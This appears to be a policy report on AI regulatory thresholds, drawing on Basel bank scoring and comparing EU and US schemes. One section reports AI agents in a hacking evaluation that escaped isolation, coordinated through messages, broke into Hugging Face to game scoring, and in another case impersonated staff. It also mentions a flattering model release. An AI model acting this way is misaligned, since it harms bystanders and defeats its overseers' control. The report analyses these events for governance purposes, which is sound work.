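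| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities it has issued | Losses spread through contracts |
| Substitutability | Assets it looks after for others, payments, underwriting, trading volume | Customers struggle to find another supplier |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets without a reliable market price, securities it may sell | Winding it up takes longer and costs more |
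| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and liabilities | Several countries must coordinate |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of about 75 of the world's largest banks, then multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total scores 300. The Committee averages the indicator scores within each category, giving half weight to underwriting and trading volume, then averages the five category scores to get the final score.

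In the 2019 version of its standard, the Basel Committee gives the example of an imaginary bank with €2 trillion of the sample's €80 trillion in exposures, so the bank scores 250 for size.

| Category | Indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 250 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 300, 125, 200 | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | 500, 2,000, 10 | 836.7, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | 375, 400, 400 | 391.7 |
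| Cross-border activity | 75, 50 | 62.5 |

The bank's category scores add up to 1,412.5, and a fifth of that, rounded, gives it a score of 283. The 2,000 reflects the bank's holding a fifth of all the assets that banks in the sample hold for other people. The Committee caps substitutability at 500 because the category affected the scores of banks that dominate such services more than the Committee intended. Without the cap, this bank would score 350. Trading volume, a later addition to the category, would make no difference because the bank is already over the cap.

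A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and its "bucket" determines how much extra capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) it needs. The percentages below come from the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers*, and the number of banks comes from Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks on the 2026 list |
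|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets adjusted for how likely they are to lose value. If the imaginary bank had €1 trillion of them, it would need €15 billion of extra capital, or €20 billion without the cap. The Committee set the thresholds so that the top bucket would start empty, to deter banks from growing further. If a bank enters it, the Committee will add a sixth bucket at 4.5%. Supervisors can override the scores, but only in exceptional cases.

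### What size misses

Suppose a large domestic lender scores 200 for size and 50 in each of the other categories. Its average is 80, well below the cutoff. A smaller bank that specialises in looking after other investors' securities might score 60 for size, 100 for interconnectedness, 500 for substitutability, 50 for complexity and 100 for cross-border activity. Its average is 162, so it needs extra capital, while the lender, more than three times its size, does not. State Street and BNY Mellon, two real banks of this type, are in the lowest bucket.

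The other categories also affect the scores of banks that are large by any measure. In November 2026, BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down, the only changes that year (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). According to Portfolio, complexity had the strongest effect on that year's scores.

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a reckless bank and a careful one with the same 13 figures get the same score.

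### Smaller figures in December

Banks report their figures as of the end of the financial year, so a bank just below a threshold has a reason to shrink briefly in December. In *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz tested whether banks do this, using quarterly data from 70 large banks between 2010 and 2022. They compared banks just below a bucket threshold with banks above or far from one. The two groups behaved alike until the extra capital requirements began in 2016. After that, the banks just below a threshold cut their derivatives at year-end by significantly more than the other banks did.

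Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of the yearly contraction to the scoring system. That is nearly half of the total and 3 to 5% of the world's privately traded derivatives by face value. They are less sure about repos, a kind of short-term loan, where a bank's business model explains more of the pattern. Because scores are shares of a total, when a few banks shrink their figures, every other bank's score rises. In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) consulted on replacing year-end figures with averages over the year.

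If a threshold on AI developers' compute stock used a single date, developers could game it the same way, for example by renting out a data centre for the last week of December and taking it back in January. Training compute is harder to hide this way because it accumulates. For user numbers, Europe already uses a six-month average, which works much like the Committee's proposed fix.

### Technology suppliers that banks depend on

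Financial regulators in the EU and Britain also oversee some of the banks' technology suppliers, using criteria similar to interconnectedness and substitutability. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate providers as "critical". According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities started from the registers in which financial firms must list their technology contracts. PwC Legal lists the criteria as systemic reliance, substitutability, concentration and the potential impact of a disruption. In November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

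Britain's regime for critical third parties rests on a 2023 act. The Treasury designates the companies, and the Bank of England and two other regulators write the rules and can investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Oversight covers only the services these companies provide to finance (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, 2026), and the law sets no limit on how many companies the Treasury can add.

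**Neither list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models.** Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reported on 2 December 2026 that Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, thought AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. An official at Ireland's central bank expected a designation "sooner rather than later". In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first British list contained only cloud and technology companies. The committee welcomed it but said that specific AI firms might need to be added, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties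 regime* (2026).

Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but they are on the lists mainly because of their cloud services. A bank that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud depends on a designated supplier and on a developer that no financial regulator has designated. Supervisors could examine how Amazon prevents outages, but they would have much less power over a faulty update Anthropic made to the model.

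These regimes are best suited to the risk of outages. A Google Cloud failure disrupted several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

The United States has no close equivalent. Its Financial Stability Oversight Council can put systemically important nonbank companies under Federal Reserve supervision, but only if they are financial companies. A March 2026 proposal would largely restore the Council's 2019 guidance on using this power (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). American regulators can also examine some companies that provide services to banks.

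### Proposals to include AI developers

Vipra and Korinek suggested borrowing from bank regulation in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They worried that a few leading models might come to direct production across the economy. Instead of requiring extra capital, regulators would require developers to invest in safety research in proportion to the risks. Developers would also publish basic information about their models, test results and safety precautions, and give researchers more access than commercial customers get.

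*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a scheme closer to the bank buckets, in which a company's obligations grow with its systemic importance. It cites the empty top bucket as a precedent for discouraging concentration. The aim is partly to prevent AI companies from becoming too big to fail and partly to limit their influence over important processes in society. The Basel Committee has no indicator for that kind of influence.

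Other proposals cover only the financial sector. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) would designate a developer as a critical supplier if many financial firms' AI agents ran on its model. The criteria are how material the service is, how easily firms could replace it, and how many rely on it. The paper also calls for surcharges and limits on concentration, arguing that each additional agent makes a shared model a more valuable target for attackers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) makes much the same argument about finance that Kleinberg and Raghavan made about hiring.

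Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) compare features of AI, including concentration, similar models, excessive trust and speed, with the usual sources of financial crises, including interconnectedness and lack of substitutability. A scheme confined to finance would still leave out a developer that hospitals or power companies could not do without.

### The five categories applied to AI

These proposals borrow the idea of systemic importance, but a regulator would still have to choose indicators to measure it. The translation below is this report's own analysis, and no regulator uses it.

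| Bank category | Possible counterpart for an AI developer | Data that exist |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Inference compute, or tokens processed | Outside estimates and a few company announcements |
| Interconnectedness | Businesses that depend on its models, and cloud suppliers it shares with rivals | European registers of financial firms' contracts, but little for other sectors |
| Substitutability | Time customers need to switch models, and rivals' spare capacity | Almost none |
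| Complexity | Models, agents and products that depend on one another | Mostly developers' internal records |
| Cross-border activity | Users and business customers abroad | European user counts for some services |

A developer's interconnectedness includes both the customers that depend on its models and the cloud companies it depends on, which may also supply its rivals. Anthropic rents many of its chips from Google, so a business that kept Google's Gemini as a backup for Claude could lose both in one Google outage. Contract registers might show that a bank buys cloud services from Google without showing which models its software uses.

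Substitutability depends less on how many customers a developer has than on how long each would need to switch to another model. Suppose one developer has 10,000 business customers who could each switch in a day, and another has 1,000 who would each need 60 days to rewrite and test their software. If both developers failed, the first group would lose a combined 10,000 days of service and the second 60,000. Regulators could collect data on switching times by asking large customers to run on a backup model for a day as a drill.

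Rivals also need enough chips to take on the extra work. Epoch AI estimates that serving customers used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If Anthropic had taken over those customers at the end of the year and needed the same amount of compute, it would have used nearly three-quarters of its stock.

The Basel cutoff would need changing too. In a sample of 75 banks, the average share is 133 points, close to the threshold of 130. With ten developers, the average would be 1,000 and nearly all of them would be on the list. Relative scores do not go out of date as compute grows, but they also would not change if every developer's models became ten times as important to the economy, which is another drawback for AI.

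### Harm from a solvent developer

A failing bank spreads losses because it can't repay its creditors and may have to sell assets at prices that hurt other banks. Extra capital absorbs losses before they reach creditors. An AI developer's bankruptcy might do less lasting damage, because much of its computing power would still exist, often in data centres that other companies own, and a buyer could take over the models. The nearest equivalent of bank capital might be a reserve that paid to keep the models running for a few months while customers moved elsewhere.

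That reserve would do nothing about harm from a solvent developer. OpenAI was solvent when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o and when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Safety research is a more relevant requirement than capital, but its effect is harder to predict, because doubling a safety budget might not prevent twice as many faults, while each euro of capital absorbs a euro of losses.

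The Basel method also assumes that a bank has failed and measures the damage that follows. This approach works reasonably well for an AI outage, since the damage depends on who was relying on the model. But if someone used a model to make a biological weapon, the damage would depend mostly on the weapon. A developer with no customers would score almost zero for interconnectedness or substitutability, even if a thief could copy a dangerous model from its servers.

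Scoring companies separately would also miss the correlated errors that Kim, Garg and colleagues found between different developers' models. A bank might replace its fraud-detection model with another developer's within a day and still overlook the same fraud, because both models make the same errors.

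## The same five developers under each scheme

The European and American schemes classify the largest AI developers the same way but most others differently. Five invented companies illustrate how large the differences are.

- The **market leader** has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It takes in $20 billion a year, has spent $30 billion on AI development in the past 36 months and has 150 million users in the EU.
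- The **closed lab** has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only internally. It has no revenue and has spent $3 billion in the same period.
- The **open-weight lab** has released a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which people have downloaded tens of millions of times. It takes in $200 million a year and has spent $400 million.
- The **app maker** runs a companion chatbot on the market leader's model, which it fine-tuned with 10^23 FLOP. It has spent $50 million and has 60 million monthly users in the EU and 30 million in the United States.
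- The **conglomerate** makes cars, among other things, and takes in $100 billion a year. It has spent $900 million on AI and trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which few outsiders use.

OpenAI is the real company most like the market leader. ChatGPT's search feature alone has 185.6 million European users, and OpenAI probably spent about $8 billion on computing for research and training in 2025.

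The closed lab resembles Safe Superintelligence, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as having a valuation of $32 billion and a website of about 320 words. The company's training compute and spending are not public, so the closed lab's figures are only a guess at what such a company's might be.

DeepSeek is the same kind of company as the open-weight lab, but its V3 model was much smaller. At $2 per chip-hour, $6 million in direct costs would cover about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold and a tenth of what the invented lab used. Character.AI is the nearest match for the app maker, though this rests only on Ball's guess, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that it has enough users to meet the draft's test. The conglomerate has no obvious real counterpart.

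On the grid of computing power and breadth of use, the market leader is high on both, and the app maker has wide use but little compute. The open-weight lab is also widely used, and its compute is above Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations but below America's 10^26. The closed lab and the conglomerate are in the same group, with much compute and little use, but some schemes treat them in opposite ways.

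### The results

| | AI Act (10^25 FLOP) | SB 53 (10^26, then $500 million revenue) | FRONTIER Act (10^26, then revenue and spending) | Ball's draft ($1 billion spending, or 25 million US users) | Digital Services Act (45 million EU users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | Systemic-risk duties | Large developer | Very large developer | Safety framework and model specification | Top tier |
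| Closed lab | Probably nothing | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | Safety framework | Nothing |
| Open-weight lab | Systemic-risk duties | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| App maker | Rules for AI systems only | Nothing | Probably nothing | Model specification | Top tier, if it is a platform or search engine |
| Conglomerate | Systemic-risk duties | Large developer | Lowest tier | Nothing | Nothing |

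The AI Act, SB 53 and the Digital Services Act are in force, but the FRONTIER Act and Ball's draft are not law. The FRONTIER Act column uses the bill's July text.

Some of the results depend on facts that the descriptions leave out. The table assumes that:

- all the models are general-purpose, and all five companies do business in California;
- the market leader has at least 25 million American users, some of them possibly minors, and at least 45 million of its European users search the web with its chatbot;
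- the open-weight lab runs a chatbot of its own, which is below both user thresholds;
- each company's spending counts in full under both American definitions.

### The closed lab

Only Ball's draft, which has no test for revenue or release, would require a safety framework from the closed lab. The other schemes exempt the lab or put it in their lowest tier because it sells and releases nothing.

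The European result is the least certain in the table. The AI Act covers general-purpose models when a company places them on the market, but it also covers AI systems that are only put into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes two readings of these rules and favors the second. On the first, a company that only runs a model in-house has no duties as a model provider. On the second, a frontier company makes its internal model part of an AI system by giving it tools and permissions. Once that system is in service, the model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes.

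The recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly limits the exemption to models without systemic risk. The closed lab's model took twenty times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the exemption would not cover it.

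The table entry is still "probably nothing", on the assumption that the lab uses the model only in the United States and only for research. In that case the lab has put no system into service in the EU, and the recital separately excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. If staff at a Dublin office started using the model for everyday work, the Commission would have a reasonable case that the Act applied. A court might still prefer the first reading, because a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it.

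In the United States, the closed lab is a frontier developer under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but it owes no transparency report under either because it has deployed nothing. Sharing the model with outside testers would not change this. SB 53 does not count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, according to the definitions reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, and the federal bill has the same exception.

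SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives bill differ more on incidents. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's parameters or loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The House bill has no such condition for either, so if a thief copied the closed lab's model, the lab would have to report the theft within 72 hours even if no one was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the bill's "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

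A report might not lead to any action. According to the same commentary, the bill gives officials no power to demand documents and doesn't require them to act on what they learn. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to hire a verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts their number at roughly five. The Secretary could order the closed lab to stop using its model, but might not know of a reason to do so.

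Employees may be the most likely people to warn about a company with no customers. SB 53 protects safety staff who report dangers at both the closed lab and large developers. The July bill would let anyone submit an incident report but has no whistleblower protection.

Putting the closed lab in the lowest federal tier also means assuming that the interest on its savings isn't revenue. If the interest counted as revenue, the lab would probably be a large developer.

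### The open-weight lab

The open-weight lab trained its model with five times the compute of the European threshold and half that of the American one. Downloads don't change the lab's result in any column, because neither user count includes people who run a downloaded copy.

An open licence doesn't reduce the lab's European duties. Providers of open models can usually skip some documentation, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. The European Commission withdraws both exemptions once a model has systemic risk. A Chinese lab of this size would therefore have to appoint an EU representative, carry out the safety testing and report incidents.

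One of the lab's two ways to avoid heavier duties is to argue that a model with a tenth of the market leader's compute doesn't match the most advanced models. If the Commission agreed, the lab would have no heavier duties under any of the five schemes.

The other is to tell Europeans not to use the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), when a company builds a model from outside the EU into a product that it sells there, the original developer is normally the provider. But if the developer has explicitly excluded European use, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead. A small firm that ignored the exclusion could then become the provider of a model with systemic risk, and have to evaluate it despite not having trained it and perhaps knowing little about it.

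The American gap closes only slightly if the lab keeps growing. A new model three times as large would pass 10^26, but with $200 million in revenue and $400 million in spending, the lab would enter only the lowest tier under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

### The app maker

The app maker has the smallest budget of the five but would still have to publish a model specification under Ball's draft. The draft treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting version, and the chatbot has more than 25 million American users. The fine-tuning cost about $110,000 at the computing prices assumed for the other thresholds. The draft exempts companies that use an unmodified model, so the app maker could probably avoid this requirement by giving the model written instructions instead of fine-tuning it, and its users might hardly notice.

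In Europe, the app maker doesn't count as a model provider because its fine-tuning used one five-thousandth of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold. It has duties only for the AI system it sells.

This holds even if the market leader keeps its training compute secret. When the original figure is unknown, a substitute applies, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The substitute is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the overview from artificialintelligenceact.eu. The app maker's fine-tuning used far less compute than the first figure but three times the second. If it had started from a smaller model whose compute it couldn't find out, the same fine-tuning would have made it a provider, though it would only have to document its own changes.

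The FRONTIER Act is less clear about fine-tuning than California's SB 53, which covers a developer only if the computing power it has used itself, or intends to use, is above the threshold. The federal bill leaves out that condition and says that the total includes the original training run. On a broad reading, anyone who fine-tunes a model above 10^26 operations has trained a frontier model, so the app maker would be a frontier developer. The narrower reading seems likelier, because the bill refers to a developer that trained the model "using" that much computing power, and its sponsors say they want to spare small companies. But the broad reading would expose the app maker to penalties of up to $1 million a day, so the drafters would do well to restore California's wording.

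Even on the narrow reading, the app maker could lose its product to a federal order, because an emergency order against the market leader's model would also apply to versions fine-tuned from it unless the order exempted them. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

How the Digital Services Act treats the chatbot depends on what the chatbot does. If it only holds private conversations and never searches the web, it is probably neither a platform nor a search engine, so its 60 million European users wouldn't affect its tier. If it searches the web to answer questions, the Commission could treat it like ChatGPT. If users can publish characters for strangers to talk to, it looks more like a platform. In the last two cases, its tier could depend on whether the count includes all its users or only those who use the search or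 publishing feature.

### The conglomerate

California treats the conglomerate more strictly than the closed lab, although the closed lab has trained a model nearly twice as large and spent more than three times as much on AI. The conglomerate must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, while the closed lab has to do neither. The conglomerate's car sales account for the difference. The New York and Illinois laws would give the same result.

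The federal bill would put the two companies in the same tier because the closed lab fails the revenue test and the conglomerate fails the spending test. Spending another $100 million on AI would make the conglomerate a large developer. Ball's draft would require a framework from it at the same level of spending.

In Europe, the conglomerate would still have systemic-risk duties if it stopped offering the model to outsiders but used it internally in ways that affected them. The European Commission counts uses that are essential to a product, such as designing the cars, and uses that affect the rights of people in the EU, such as choosing whom to hire at a European factory.

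The American results depend on a small margin. If the conglomerate had used a tenth less compute, it would have no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Both texts count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. If these made up 15% of the total, the original training run took about 9.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The developer would then have crossed the threshold while improving a finished model, perhaps without much thought and possibly after customers had started to use it.

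### Common duties and different tests

The schemes written for AI have similar requirements once they apply. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Ball's draft all require a framework that explains how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Europe's systemic-risk duties include much of this. All of the schemes rely first on figures that the companies calculate themselves.

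The schemes differ in which harms they address. CSIS finds that the European rules are broader than every American state law in the models, risks and harms they cover. The state laws and bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU includes violations of rights and harm to the environment. If a companion chatbot made its users more isolated, that harm would not meet the American definition of a catastrophe, however many users it had. Only Ball's specification and the Digital Services Act would give the app maker duties aimed at that kind of harm.

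If the app maker counts as a platform, no two schemes impose their heavier duties on the same set of companies. Much of the difference comes from how the schemes combine their tests. If a company had to meet only one of the FRONTIER Act's two money tests, the closed lab and the conglomerate would both count as large.

Anthropic has proposed a version of the second approach. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the company's June policy framework, which Anthropic has since turned into a draft bill and shared with members of Congress. The framework covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue is above $500 million or their annual AI research budget is above $1 billion. Car sales would not count, so the conglomerate would be exempt, although it would be covered in California. The closed lab would be covered in any year when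 it spent more than $1 billion, but if it spread its $3 billion evenly over three years, it would never exceed the threshold.

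## Where compute and reach fail to predict harm

There is little evidence yet on whether any of these thresholds would pick out the developers that cause harm, because the laws are new and disasters are rare. The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### A break-in with no users

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. None of its models had solved 198 of the exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. Agents stuck on those exercises found ways to leave messages for one another, then to reach the internet, and finally to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company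 never intended to release.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Those 700 seem to have wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so they could get credit for the impossible exercises. They had misunderstood the scoring, and the break-in did not improve their results. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began.

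The research model had no users outside the company, so counting users would not have predicted the harm to Hugging Face, which was a bystander. Any test that starts at release, including a licence to release, would have come too late.

Size was a better guide to which company to watch than to which model. OpenAI was the largest known user of AI compute at the end of 2025 and would be in the heaviest tier of both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. But OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its current models at the time, so if "scale" means training compute, a compute threshold would have treated the two alike. The two investigations point to other causes, such as impossible tasks, weakened safeguards, very long reasoning and a shared software store where agents could see each other's activity.

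Much smaller organisations have made similar mistakes. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a firm that tests its models, ran hacking exercises in an environment that was misconfigured and open to the internet. In October 2026, agents in an evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A testing firm that trains no large models and has few customers would fall below every threshold for compute, revenue, research spending or users. Three incidents are too few to show how often small firms fail compared with large ones, but they suggest that much of the risk depends on how carefully an organisation isolates its agents, which no coverage trigger measures.

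### Cheaper to train and cheaper to use

Size would be a more lasting guide to danger if dangerous abilities stayed expensive. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens as they get cheaper. A developer invests i dollars in training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, f_h(i), and the developer's algorithms turn those operations into performance, p:

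p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper computing and better algorithms have two effects over time. Suppose that over some period the price of computing halves, and better algorithms also halve the operations needed for any given performance. A model that used to cost $400 million now costs $100 million, so more developers can reach that level of performance. This is the **access effect**. A developer that still spends $400 million gets a model that would once have cost $1.6 billion, which is the **performance effect**. After another such period, the original model costs $25 million, and spending $400 million produces a model that would once have cost $6.4 billion.

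A dangerous ability therefore tends to appear first at the developers that spend the most and then spread to smaller ones, while the largest move on to new abilities. The leaders keep their advantage unless performance has a ceiling. For example, software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending barely improves it. Some dangers may have a ceiling too. If a model can already guide someone through making a weapon, a much better model may not make the weapon much more dangerous.

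Estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years at the slow end of that range, and in less than seven months at the fast end. The compute needed would have fallen from the American threshold to the European one, but the ability would be just as dangerous.

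Small developers may not benefit fully from those rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some important improvements save more compute at large scale than at small scale. If so, the average rate measured at the frontier overstates how quickly a developer with a modest budget catches up, and compute thresholds should stay useful for longer than that average implies.

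The cost of using AI has fallen faster than the cost of training it, if the low estimates for training are right. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls fastest just after a level of performance is first reached, by 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

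These figures should not be applied to training. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million at the prices assumed for the American thresholds. Dividing that by 13 would suggest that a rival could match the result a year later for under $9 million. Dividing by three, the low estimate for algorithms, gives about $37 million. Running costs can also fall for reasons that don't help a new developer, such as an established company cutting its profit margin.

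The two costs also affect different thresholds. Cheaper training lets developers below a compute or spending threshold build models with abilities that used to require exceeding it. Cheaper use spreads existing models and makes revenue tests a weaker measure of reach, because after a 13-fold fall in prices, $500 million in sales pays for 13 times as much work as before. The two costs are connected mainly through distillation, which is easier when the teacher model's output is cheap.

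### Models that leave the company

How widely people use an open-weight model does not depend on how large its developer is. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026. The model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

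Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only about 104 billion are active for any one token. Under the 6PD formula, a model with that many active parameters passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 after about 160 trillion. Leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion in early 2025, as Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, and Moonshot added a large round of reinforcement learning. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore probably above the European threshold and could easily be below the American one.

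An open-weight model's reach is harder to estimate than its compute. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, which Uren (2026) discusses in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. The report found that in August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter mostly handles traffic from software developers, so this figure doesn't represent all American AI use. The report also warns that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, since a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines leaves no billing record.

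A developer's user count can miss people who use its model through another company's product. The developer of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A programmer who uses Composer 2 is Cursor's customer, and Moonshot may have no record of that person. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, so under affiliate aggregation Cursor's sales now count towards SpaceX's size. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb, another company in the House investigation, uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Travellers who contact Airbnb for help would not appear among Alibaba's users either.

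Revenue also misses most of this activity. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that open-weight models were eight of the ten most used on OpenRouter in August 2026, yet closed developers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The figures are about a year apart, so they aren't strictly comparable, but only a very large shift in market share could close the gap.

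Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and Pilz and colleagues call the resulting spread irreversible. A threshold based on users might bring the developer under a law only months after release, too late to restrict who has the model, though the developer could still test it and publish a framework. For open-weight models, duties that depend on reach would have to apply before release, based on expected reach.

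Most people who use Kimi K3.1 Pro will do so through a hosting company, because its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is far too much for a home computer. Hosts can count their traffic, so a regulator could measure the model's reach better by adding up their figures for it than by asking Moonshot. The total would still leave out large companies that run the model on their own servers, which may be some of the heaviest users.

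### More computing after training

A model can also become more capable without further training, most familiarly by reasoning for longer. In the Hugging Face incident, agents became more capable by working together. METR found that they accomplished things none of them could have managed alone. Some risked failing their own exercises to run experiments for the group. OpenAI also says that pooling work and computing power took the agents well beyond what any one of them might have achieved.

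A group of agents like this can use very little computing power compared with training. If 1,000 agents running a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro processed 10 million tokens each, they would use about 2 × 10^21 operations, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token. That is about a five-thousandth of Europe's training threshold.

Adding inference to the compute count would therefore not solve the problem. The 1,000 agents would process 10 billion tokens in total. By May 2026, Google's models were processing 320,000 times as many in a month. A threshold on total inference would cover the makers of popular chatbots long before it covered anyone running a coordinated attack.

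Compute stock is a somewhat better guide, since it limits how many agents a company can run at once. But the number of agents each chip can run is rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A fixed limit in H100-equivalents would therefore allow more agents every year.

### Who reaches new abilities first

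Supporters of compute and spending thresholds can accept all of this and still argue, with good reason, that the thresholds are meant to find the developers who will meet new dangers first, and that large spenders are still those developers. Events in 2026 mostly support them. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also came from one of the largest developers.

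Other developers' lag behind the leaders is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* lists a separate comparison for hacking. AISI runs its own hacking tests. The engineer Sebastian Raschka looks up how long before each major open-weight model's release a closed model had already reached the same score, a method summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on an online forum, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with secret ones.

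| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| HeadTopics, December 2026 | General ability at release | Mostly 2–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

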